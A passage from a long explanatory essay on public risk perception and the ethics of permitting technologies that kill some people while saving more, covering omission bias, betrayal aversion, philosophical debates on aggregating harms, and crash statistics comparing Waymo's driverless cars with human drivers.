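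The replication also gives a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity alone frightens people. In 2013, better-known risks tended to get higher risk scores once the analysis took dread into account. But hardly anything on the list was new by then, so the study can't show how people react to a technology that has just arrived. It also had only 75 participants, so most of the shifts for single items are at most suggestive.

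### Harm from acting

These ratings measure how people see different dangers but do not explain why people would refuse a choice that lowers their overall risk. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested one explanation in 1990. They asked participants to imagine that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants then gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine that they would accept.

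Someone who only wanted the child to live should have accepted any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people set a much lower limit. Among those who were reluctant, it averaged about 5 in 10,000, so they would have left the child facing twice the risk rather than cause a death themselves. They gave similar answers when they imagined setting policy for many children. Some said they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but not, or not as much, for a death from the flu.

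Psychologists call this omission bias. It may help to explain the excessive caution that Milton Friedman saw in drug regulators.

Other researchers have questioned how common the bias is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb ran new versions of the vaccine experiment in 2003 and found little sign of a general preference for doing nothing. They thought people were avoiding whichever choice they would regret more, whether that was acting or not acting. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues combined 21 samples and found a moderate bias on average, stronger when people were assigning blame than when they were making decisions. Omission bias therefore seems to be real, but it is probably a better guide to how the public will judge a regulator after a death than to what most parents will do.

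### Harm from a safety device

People react especially badly to deaths caused by something that was supposed to protect them. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff named this "betrayal aversion" in 2003. In one of their experiments, participants chose between two cars at the same price. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2 percent chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had only a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the air bag itself would kill them.

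| Deaths among 10,000 drivers in serious crashes | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by the impact | 200 | 100 |
| Killed by the air bag | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 101 |

More than two-thirds of Koehler and Gershoff's participants chose the more dangerous option when the safer one carried a risk of betrayal. They had not misread the numbers, since most people in another group took the lower risk when given a plain choice between 2 percent and 1.01 percent. Similar choices about vaccines and smoke alarms had similar results.

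The second air bag in Koehler and Gershoff's questionnaire prevents 100 deaths for each one it causes, close to the real record of 95 to one. Americans nonetheless kept their air bags. Federal law required them in new cars by the late 1990s, so most buyers never faced the choice in the questionnaire. People's stated preferences may not stop a technology once it is standard equipment, but they could well slow sales of an optional one.

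### Identified victims

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that strangers will send money to pay for one little girl's operation, but few will care if a lack of tax revenue causes slightly more deaths in the state's hospitals. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested the idea in a 2007 paper. They paid people $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity fighting hunger in Africa.

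People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened their sympathy for Rokia.

Rokia's story differed from the statistics in many ways, including its detail and her photograph. An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein isolated the effect of identification better. They asked people for donations to house a needy family. They told some people that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it soon would. Nobody learned which family it was, but people gave more when the charity had already selected one.

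Later work suggests that identifying a victim has only a small effect on helping. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two. The correlation was stronger when people saw a photograph of a single poor child. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated parts of the 2007 study with about a thousand people and found no effect, though they used hypothetical donations instead of real money.

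The experiments measure sympathy for people whom a donor could help. With air bags or drugs, it may matter more that usually nobody can identify the people who were saved.

### How safe people want driverless cars to be

A driverless car could provoke several of these reactions at once. It is new, its passengers can't control it, and its makers promote it as a way to prevent crashes. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China to try to measure how much safer it would have to be, and published the results in *Risk Analysis* in 2019. They presented different people with different levels of fatal risk, for either driverless or human-driven cars, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. They then compared the risk levels at which the two kinds of car were equally accepted.

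Survey respondents found driverless cars as tolerable as human-driven ones only if the driverless cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times lower than that of present traffic. If every car were driverless and people travelled just as far, the 36,640 American road deaths projected for 2025 would fall to roughly 7,300 to 9,200 a year under the first standard and to fewer than 400 under the second.

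Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found two causes of such demands in three studies published together in 2021, with 4,566 participants. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a person over a computer program even when the program performs better. The other is that most people believe they drive better than average.

Suppose a driverless car has half the average driver's risk of a fatal crash. Someone who believes their own risk is only a quarter of the average would think that switching to that car doubles the danger. Such confidence is common. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88 percent of American students and 77 percent of Swedish students placed themselves in the safer half of their group. Slovic called such confidence "dangerous" in the 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* because people who feel in control may take less care.

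Those students can't all have been right, since only half of a group can be in its safer half. But most drivers could be safer than the average, because a minority who drink, speed or look at their phones cause a large share of the deaths and raise the average death rate. A sober, careful driver can therefore reasonably compare a driverless car with drivers like themselves rather than with the average driver.

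Agarwal and De Freitas found that Americans want less automation for themselves than for other people, according to Rafe and Das (2026) in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*. The difference came from how people rated their own driving, not from what they thought automated cars could do, which supports the overconfidence explanation. Rafe and Das also describe a study that found pedestrians and cyclists view driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers do. That makes sense if control is part of the issue, since someone on foot never had control of the car.

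Shariff and his co-authors found both biases hard to change and concluded that promoters of driverless cars may be wrong to stress safety so heavily. People who already think they are safe drivers may care more about being able to read or sleep on the way to work.

### Bad human drivers and support for AI

Many Americans think the human drivers around them are dangerous, so one might expect them to welcome AI drivers. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 49 percent said that people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier, and 78 percent called drivers distracted by phones a major local problem.

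Rafe and Das tested the idea with answers from 5,410 adults in that survey. They combined people's views on six local problems, including speeding, drunk driving and danger to cyclists, into one measure of concern, then compared it with answers on whether AI would be better or worse than a human at driving someone from one place to another.

Concern about local driving had two opposite effects on how people rated AI driving. Among people with the same general attitude to AI, those more worried about local drivers rated AI driving about 0.04 points higher on a four-point scale. But the more worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating by 0.025 points. The combined effect was about 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from zero. General attitudes to AI mattered far more. A typical step up in enthusiasm went with a rating about a third of a point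 higher.

The two researchers suggest that danger on the roads makes people more anxious about every kind of risk, including risk from AI. A single survey can't establish that, since anxious people may worry about both. The researchers' own checks showed that a very slight unmeasured influence could account for the indirect effect. People who were more concerned about driving also rated AI higher at writing news stories, which is hard to explain as a reaction to bad drivers. Despite the paper's title, the main measure recorded how serious people thought driving problems were, not whether driving had got worse. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that frustration with human drivers will win people over to driverless cars.

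### Mistakes or reasons?

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, tends to treat these reactions as errors. In books such as *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that people judge risks with mental shortcuts and that vivid fears make them overlook how unlikely a danger is. He argues that regulators who follow the public will spend heavily on small risks and neglect large ones. He uses the air bag experiment as an example. He thinks a rule against betraying trust is usually a good one, but that it fails when it leads people to choose the car that is more likely to kill them.

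Slovic takes a more favourable view of the public, writing in *Science* in 1987 that there is "wisdom as well as error" in how ordinary people see risk. Experts mostly use "risk" to mean expected deaths, while ordinary people also consider who bears the danger, whether those people agreed to it, whether it threatens future generations and whether the institution in charge can be trusted. The public can estimate deaths separately when asked. Slovic and colleagues therefore think some disputes about risk arise because the two sides use the word differently.

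In 2006, Slovic, the law professor Dan Kahan and others published a critical review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people's fears often express their values and their ideas of a good society, so a government that leaves decisions about risk to experts overrules citizens' values as well as their factual beliefs. Sunstein replied that values don't determine whether something is dangerous, and that many fears rest on factual mistakes.

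He is clearly right about some of the evidence. The League members' guess of 6,900 smoking deaths was too low by a factor of more than twenty, and no theory of consent or fairness can justify that error. The air bag choice is also hard to defend. The same driver faces both risks, knows the odds and gets the benefit, so choosing the first car only makes that driver more likely to die.

Slovic's argument is stronger when the risks fall on different people. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car did not choose to ride in it, and a family living next to a reactor bears more of the danger than distant customers who use the same electricity. People can want extra protection for them without misunderstanding the statistics. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, also treats an accident that could kill 50 people at once as a special case.

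Trust is another reason, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows. It caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet it changed the whole American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treated the accident as a sign of future trouble. That can be sensible when an accident reveals that experts understood a technology less well than they had claimed. A driverless car crash may deserve more attention than an ordinary crash for the same reason, since thousands of other cars may be running the same software. This is a reason to demand investigation and better evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that driverless cars should have to be five times safer.

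Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that the psychologists' surveys of individuals overlook the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas went further that year, arguing that the real dispute was over who makes the decisions and who bears the burdens. If they are right, correcting people's beliefs about death rates will not end the dispute.

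Sunstein accepts that even baseless fear does harm, and that governments may have to respond to it if information doesn't calm people. This could matter for driverless cars. If people refuse to ride in one that is only slightly safer than their own driving, and keep driving themselves, the car will prevent few deaths, however good its record.

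## Is it wrong to accept some deaths in order to prevent more?

A driver who rejects a safer car because its air bag might kill them is weighing two risks to the same life. But a government that approves a technology usually saves some people and kills others, and those who die gain nothing from the lives saved. Utilitarians think this difference doesn't change what the government should do, but many other philosophers think it can.

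### The utilitarian case

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and a vaccine would prevent all those deaths but kill 100 recipients a year. A utilitarian would use the vaccine, because 9,900 more people would live each year. Each of the 100 would lose as much by dying as any victim of the disease, and a utilitarian gives all these losses equal weight. An official who refused the vaccine to protect the 100 would value each of their lives above the lives of 100 people the disease would kill.

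Utilitarians judge delay in the same way. If the official waits a year, 9,900 more people will die than if doctors start using the vaccine at once. Waiting is neutral only for someone who ignores deaths from the disease, though people tend to think of it as the neutral choice. As with any new drug, waiting for better evidence can still prevent more deaths than it causes, but a utilitarian would want an estimate of both numbers and would not accept caution as a reason in itself.

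The case for accepting some deaths is strongest when nobody knows who will die. Everyone offered the vaccine then faces a much smaller risk of death with it than without it, so each has a selfish reason to want it. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi extended this idea to policies that help some people and hurt others. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the policy with the highest average welfare. Critics reply that nobody is in that position. A family living beside a reactor, for example, already knows that it bears more of the risk than people who live farther away.

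### Lives for lives and lives for convenience

The vaccine trades lives for lives, while cars and alcohol mostly trade lives for convenience or pleasure. Calabresi, who invented the story of the deity's gift, distinguished between these trades in a passage that Keating reprints in *Pricelessness and Life* (2005). Planners of the Mont Blanc tunnel between France and Italy could expect about one worker to die for each kilometre of tunnel. Calabresi accepted that the tunnel might save more lives than that by reducing road accidents, but he thought most dangerous projects could not be justified this way. Railways, for example, cross roads at ground level to save money.

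Someone can approve of the vaccine and still object to the level crossing if they believe a death is worse than any number of inconveniences. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that this position is much harder to defend than it looks.

Norcross starts with an apparent counterexample to his view, in which a vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He thinks some number of headaches could justify the killing, though most people disagree. One of his arguments compares harms in steps. A million broken legs are plausibly worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are plausibly worse than a million broken legs. If so, ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who finds those steps too large can add smaller ones, such as sprained ankles.

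An opponent can reply that some harm on the ladder is worse than any number of slightly smaller harms, or can deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Norcross shows the problem with the second reply by imagining a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between killing one person, breaking a million legs and causing ten billion headaches. If each outcome is worse than one of the others, the driver has no permissible choice.

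### The speed limit argument

Norcross also argues that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 mph would almost certainly save many American lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet few people think the government is morally obliged to impose that limit. Anyone who does would face the same argument for a limit of 40 mph, then 30, and finally for abolishing private cars.

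He considers several ways in which fast roads might differ from killing someone to cure headaches.

| Proposed difference | Norcross's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows which deaths the higher limit caused | A governor who bombed a city to kill the unknown survivors of a disaster would be no less guilty for not knowing their names |
| Voters chose the system | Only about 39 percent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, speed limits were not an issue, and children can't vote |
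| The victims benefit too | Some are pedestrians, and some die from the extra pollution |
| The victims accepted the risk | Children did not, and many adults can reach shops and doctors only by road |
| The deaths are not certain | Forcing someone to play Russian roulette with one empty chamber in a thousand would be no better than shooting them |

Each answer is reasonable, but the best reply combines several of the differences. If five million people take a headache pill that kills one user in five million, about one will die, yet few people would think it wrong to sell the pill. Killing a bystander to cure the same five million headaches seems monstrous. Both cases trade one life for the same relief, but the people who take the pill each run a tiny risk for their own benefit. People who accept fast roads may be accepting this kind of risk, rather than the general principle that enough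 convenience outweighs a life. The comparison holds only in part, because roads also kill people who weren't driving.

A year later, Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reached the same conclusion with an argument about risk. He argued that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. It is also better for those people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. One death is therefore better than five million such headaches. The claim about headaches is plausible. The transport department values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which makes a one-in-a-million risk worth $14.20, and many people would pay that to avoid a day of pain. The claim about risk seems even more plausible, but some of Norcross's opponents reject it.

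### Scanlon's transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, gave the best-known case on the other side in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the staff must shut off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

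Bertram (2006) quoted the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* during that summer's tournament, and joked that he thought it failed as an appeal to common moral convictions. Most readers do side with Jones, at least when the audience is a few million. But if a billion people each miss 15 minutes, they lose about 28,500 years of football in total, and a utilitarian has to say that Jones must wait if the audience is large enough.

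Scanlon's answer comes from his theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together. Each viewer's complaint, about missing roughly 15 minutes of football, is much weaker than Jones's. The writer C. S. Lewis made a similar point about toothache. If two people in a room have one, nobody feels twice as much pain, though the room may contain twice as much.

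Refusing to add complaints together makes it hard to justify helping the larger group in other cases. If five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock, each swimmer has the same complaint against being left to drown. Scanlon replies that equal complaints can balance each other, so the extra swimmers on the fuller rock break the tie. His reply doesn't work when the complaints are slightly unequal. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a choice between letting one person suffer agony for a hundred years and letting a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the strongest complaint, so a strict contractualist would have to let the million suffer.

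Scanlon (2025) now writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that his formulation has "some serious problems", though he still thinks that being able to justify our actions to others is central to morality. One is how much the theory demands. If we must always favor the person with the most to lose, people in rich countries may owe almost everything they can spare to people in desperate need.

Utilitarians therefore have to give up the conviction that Jones comes first however large the audience is, and strict contractualists have to deny that a harm to a million people can matter more than a slightly larger harm to one person. Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, look for a middle position in which serious harms can add up to outweigh a death but trivial ones can't. This fits most people's reactions better than either extreme, but it is vulnerable to the ladder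 argument, because its defenders must say where on the ladder harms stop adding up.

### A vaccine that kills one in a million

With almost all technologies, unlike in Jones's case, nobody can name the victims beforehand. To apply contractualism to risk, its defenders have to decide whether a policy must be justifiable to each person given the risks they face beforehand (ex ante) or given what has actually happened to them (ex post).

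The table compares two vaccines, each given to a million people and each killing one of them. The first prevents a disease that would have killed 100 of the million, and the second prevents an illness that would have kept everyone in bed for a week but killed nobody.

| | Vaccine against the deadly disease | Vaccine against the week in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without it | 100 | 0 |
| Deaths with it | 1 | 1 |
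| Each person's position ex ante | Risk of death falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | A one-in-a-million risk of death replaces a certain week in bed |
| Gravest complaint ex post if doctors use it | A person is dead who would almost certainly have lived | A person is dead who would have lived |
| Gravest complaint ex post if they don't | 100 people are dead, almost all of whom would have lived | A week in bed |

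Both ex ante and ex post contractualists can accept the vaccine against the deadly disease. Ex ante contractualists can accept it because it improves everyone's prospects in advance. On the ex post view, the person it kills has a grave complaint, but each of the 100 people who would die without it would have an equally grave one, so the larger number decides.

The ex ante and ex post views differ on the other vaccine. It is permissible ex ante because most people would reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a week of illness. Ex post, nobody's week in bed is nearly as bad as a death, so doctors would have to withhold a vaccine that almost all their patients wanted.

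Much the same reasoning would rule out cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, whose life is much better because he and other people can drive, until a careful driver accidentally kills him while he is walking his dog. His complaint against allowing cars is graver than anyone's complaint about living without them. In a large population, almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone like Bob.

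Scanlon saw the difficulty in 1998. He allowed that a society may build a television mast to improve people's reception even if some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, as long as the builders take proper precautions and the workers can decline the job. This is sensible but leaves open how much precaution is enough, which seems to depend on how much the mast is worth to the viewers. He has since moved away from judging risks ex post, that is, by the harm people end up suffering.

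### Frick's defence of judging risk beforehand

Johann Frick, whose work helped to change Scanlon's mind, published the fullest defence of the ex ante view in 2015. In Frick's main example, as set out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), a virus will kill a million children unless doctors use one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 |
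| Random | Gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed | 1,000 |
| Selective | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail in 1,000 whom doctors can already name | 1,000 |

Frick prefers the random vaccine to the paralysing one, but the paralysing one to the selective one. To defend the first choice, he imagines a doctor with only one patient, Ann. If death scores 0, full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the random vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, to Ann, while the paralysing one is worth 8. Her doctor would therefore choose the random vaccine. All the other children are in the same position as Ann, so a doctor treating all of them can make the same choice for each. If a child dies, the doctor can truthfully tell the parents that the random vaccine was the best choice for that child at the time.

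Nobody could say that to the parents of the 1,000 children for whom the selective vaccine is certain to fail. Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and knowing that a particular person will die. An ex post contractualist would treat the random and selective vaccines alike, rejecting both even though the alternative leaves a million children with a paralysed leg.

This argument is convincing when everyone faces the same odds. It adds up the possible outcomes of one child's life without weighing one child's gains against another's losses. It also explains why the headache pill seems acceptable but killing a bystander does not. When the odds are equal, ex ante contractualists will usually agree with utilitarians, though for different reasons.

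### When people face different risks

The agreement ends when some people bear a risk without sharing the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who has no use for air travel but lives under a flight path. Falling debris might kill him, so he can object even before any accident happens. A contractualist can reply that Jeb gains from a general rule that lets people live as they choose, even when this puts others at slight risk. That is a fair answer for a very small risk, but if the rule covers every useful activity, people like Jeb could bear many risks for other people's benefit.

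Frick's treatment of known victims can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. For the same money, the company could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, which would save two of them on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because nobody else has as much at stake. For the same reason, he would reject Norcross's claim that one death is better than five million tiny risks.

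If the money would protect 1,000 other miners, it would save 20 lives on average. Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" here, and says other moral principles must override it when the loss of life is large enough. Rüger objects that this makes the theory hard to test, and that ex post contractualists could defend their own view the same way. Public health officials face versions of this choice whenever they divide money between treatment and prevention. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that the ex ante view fits many common judgements about such cases but may not fit them all.

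Knowing who will die can also change people's minds about a policy that would benefit everyone. Kamm imagines a city that lets ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that, but far fewer would accept a rule forbidding drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them whenever stopping would mean that five patients die, even though this rule could also lower everyone's risk beforehand. Some contractualists therefore combine the two views, judging the general policy ex ante but letting a person in immediate danger object.

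Rüger takes the point further with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and a bystander must choose where the villain shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their thick glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will scar those hostages for life, reducing their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. Any contractualist would save Zeta.

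Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Shooting at the weak box gives each an expected wellbeing of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives each 9.52. Every hostage has better prospects if the bystander chooses the weak box, so Frick's theory implies that the villain should kill the person inside. Rüger thinks it can't matter morally whether anyone can see who is in each box.

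The objection is serious, but it isn't decisive, because a bystander who spared the person in the weak box would be acting against what every hostage had reason to want. A bigger practical worry is that a company could make a product acceptable by not finding out whom it will kill. Frick partly answers this by accepting ignorance as a justification only when learning more would cost too much. If doctors can cheaply test patients for the virus that makes natalizumab dangerous, they must do so and then justify the drug to each patient based on that patient's own risk.

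Who faces the risk also matters for air bags. Passenger air bags saved more people than they killed, but once the 1996 data suggested that they made children less safe, nobody could honestly claim that everyone gained from them.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes another solution, discounting a complaint only if the outcome is objectively uncertain, not when people merely lack information. This would protect Zeta whether or not anyone could see her. But it would also give a full complaint against a vaccine to any patient whose genes already determine that it will kill them, and many medical risks may be of this kind.

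Judging a policy beforehand also makes it harder to explain what society owes the victims afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises the ex ante view for this reason. Since 1988 the United States has run a compensation programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on vaccines, which pays $250,000 for a death. Part of the reason for paying seems to be that a particular family lost someone to a vaccination programme that protected everyone else. A defender of the ex ante view could support the payments as insurance that everyone would want in advance, but that leaves out this reason.

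### Killing and letting die

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die, and philosophers often test this with the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the person. In both versions it is clear who acts, who dies and what would happen if the bystander did nothing.

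The difference between causing deaths and allowing them is much less clear for a risky technology. When a car kills a pedestrian, the driver, the manufacturer and the legislature that set the speed limit all contributed, but only the driver did anything that looks like killing. Whether a state seems to cause deaths or only allow them can also depend on its past policy. A state that raises its speed limit from 55 to 65 mph seems to cause extra deaths, while one that has always had a limit of 65 seems only to allow them, even if the roads and the number of deaths are the same.

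When a regulator refuses to approve a drug, the law stops the company from selling it, so the regulator does more than let patients die. Refusal is closer to holding back a lifeguard than to failing to rescue a swimmer. This supports the utilitarian argument about delay, at least for patients who know the drug's risks and still want it.

Another difficulty with always forbidding killing is that it isn't obvious whether the rule also forbids an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If it does, it would be wrong to drive to the shops.

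Norcross argues that even if killing is morally worse than letting die, it cannot always be wrong to kill one person to prevent more deaths. He imagines that Dick has wandered into a park where, in ten seconds, a device will detect him and set off a bomb that destroys all life on Earth. Jane can prevent this only by shooting him. If killing one person were worse than letting any number of people die, she would have to let everyone die, including Dick. Norcross concludes that killing is at most a finite number of times worse than letting die.

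The size of that number would greatly affect regulators' decisions. Suppose a death that a product causes counts as much as ten deaths that it prevents. Air bags, which saved 95 people for each one they killed, would pass easily. RotaShield would fail in the United States, where the National Academies committee expected it to prevent about four deaths for each one it caused, but pass in the poor country, where the figure was about 83. If a caused death counted a hundred times as much, even air bags would narrowly fail. Few people would accept that result, so the right number for a safety device is probably well below a hundred. Extra weight is also less justified when a product protects the same people it puts at risk, as most vaccines do.

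### Fair exchange and priceless lives

In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a provisional right not to have others put them at risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to travel.

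On this view, however much other people benefit, those put at risk must also get a fair return from the wider system. A factory can't justify endangering its neighbours by its customers' savings alone. Jeb might get a fair return if he benefits from other risky activities, such as the delivery of medicines by road. Current American traffic has more trouble meeting this condition, because pedestrians can do drivers little harm, while drivers kill thousands of pedestrians a year. Hansson's approach offers a clear reason to give pedestrians a better return, but it is less clear about how to measure a fair return when people disagree about what is valuable.

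Calabresi asked why people call life priceless and trade it anyway. He thought society holds both beliefs and needs both, although they conflict. When a New York Times editorial declared that no expense was too great where safety was at stake, he was tempted to send a letter congratulating the paper on its supposed decision to run its delivery trucks at 5 mph. He didn't send it, because he also saw something important in the editorial. He saw the same conflict in the Pinto case. He wrote that people want Ford to compare costs and benefits, but juries punish a company that cites the comparison to defend a gruesome death.

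Keating thinks the two beliefs can be reconciled. He argues that calling life priceless means denying that people may trade it like goods in a market, where enough of anything can buy anything else. In his view, people may still put lives at significant risk for something of comparable value, such as other lives or the means to live a decent life. His main example is the feasibility standards for workplace toxins.

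In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating puts avoiding serious injury ahead of providing ordinary benefits. He illustrates why with the example that losing the use of your hands damages almost any plan you might have, while exceptional hand-eye coordination is valuable to a tennis player but of little use to a law professor.

Keating's view explains better than Calabresi's why someone can accept road deaths without thinking that life has little value. Being able to reach work, school and hospital arguably matters about as much as avoiding a small risk to life, whereas arriving four minutes earlier does not. But Keating's rule applies only to significant risks, and whether a risk counts as significant depends on how people describe it. For example, a higher speed limit adds very little to the danger of each trip but may kill hundreds of people a year.

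The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015) doubts that critics of aggregation have any workable rule for risky conduct that isn't aggregation in another form. She is right that somebody has to compare the size of a risk with the value of an activity. But comparing the risk and benefit to one traveller is different from letting a million travellers' saved minutes outweigh the death of someone who never used the road.

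### The four products

The table shows what each view probably implies about permitting the four comparison products.

| | Medicines | Cars | Alcohol | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes, if the total benefit exceeds the harm | Yes, with stricter safety rules | Depends on the value of the pleasure and the harm of a ban | Only if a ban would do more harm |
| Ex post contractualist | Yes for deadly diseases, doubtful for mild ones | Hard to justify to the people killed | Perhaps to drinkers, not to bystanders | No, except to protect addicted smokers |
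| Ex ante contractualist (Frick) | Yes, if each patient can expect to gain | Yes for most people, doubtful for some pedestrians | Yes for moderate drinkers, doubtful for those at risk from others | No for people who start as children |
| Hansson | Yes, with fair access | Yes, if pedestrians get a fair bargain | Only with strong protection for bystanders | Not where others must breathe the smoke |
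| Keating | Yes for serious illness | Yes for basic mobility, not for extra speed | Doubtful where the risk is significant | No |

All of these views support a medicine that greatly improves its own patients' chances of survival. The same people take the risk and benefit from it, so it hardly matters whether a view adds up benefits across different people. None of the views offers much support for introducing cigarettes to people who don't smoke, though several take into account the suffering that a sudden ban would cause smokers.

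How we should treat alcohol depends partly on how responsible drinkers are for their own deaths. Scanlon thinks people have a weaker complaint about a harm they had a good opportunity to avoid. In his example, a city must remove hazardous waste and does everything reasonable to warn people to stay indoors. A resident who climbs the barriers out of curiosity can't blame the officials. An informed adult who drinks heavily is in a somewhat similar position until addiction sets in, but a child killed by a drunk driver had no such opportunity to avoid the harm.

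The views disagree most about cars. A utilitarian would keep raising the speed limit until the extra deaths and other harms outweighed the time saved, even if most of the dead were pedestrians. Hansson would ask what the pedestrians got in return, and Keating would ask whether the extra speed gave anyone a benefit comparable to a life. An ex post contractualist would have trouble justifying any speed fast enough to kill.

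## How safe must driverless cars be before their deaths are accepted?

A driverless car does the same job as the human-driven car it replaces, so researchers can compare the crashes of the two. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs robotaxis in several American cities. Its cars operate at Level 4 automation, meaning they need no human supervision but drive only in certain places and conditions.

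### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on city streets, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
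| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, cars meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one car running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Three months earlier, Waymo had reported 94 percent fewer serious crashes over 220.6 million miles. Both releases imply three such crashes, so the cars drove another 50 million miles without a serious crash. With so few crashes, chance could have contributed to the result, but the true reduction probably lies between 85 and 99 percent.

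Rear-end crashes fell least, and a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an air bag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. They had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin,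 Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it was based on two crashes.

### The human benchmark

The main difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that companies have had to report many crashes that people often don't. Until 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers fail to report to the police about half of all crashes and about a third of crashes that injure someone.

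The IIHS researchers dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They started with 977 incidents from all the operators and dropped about a quarter because the car was on private property, a human was driving or there was no real crash. They judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos. These judgments are subjective, but the researchers seem to have counted too many crashes rather than too few. Even among the crashes they felt sure a person would report, the companies recorded police involvement in only 68 percent.

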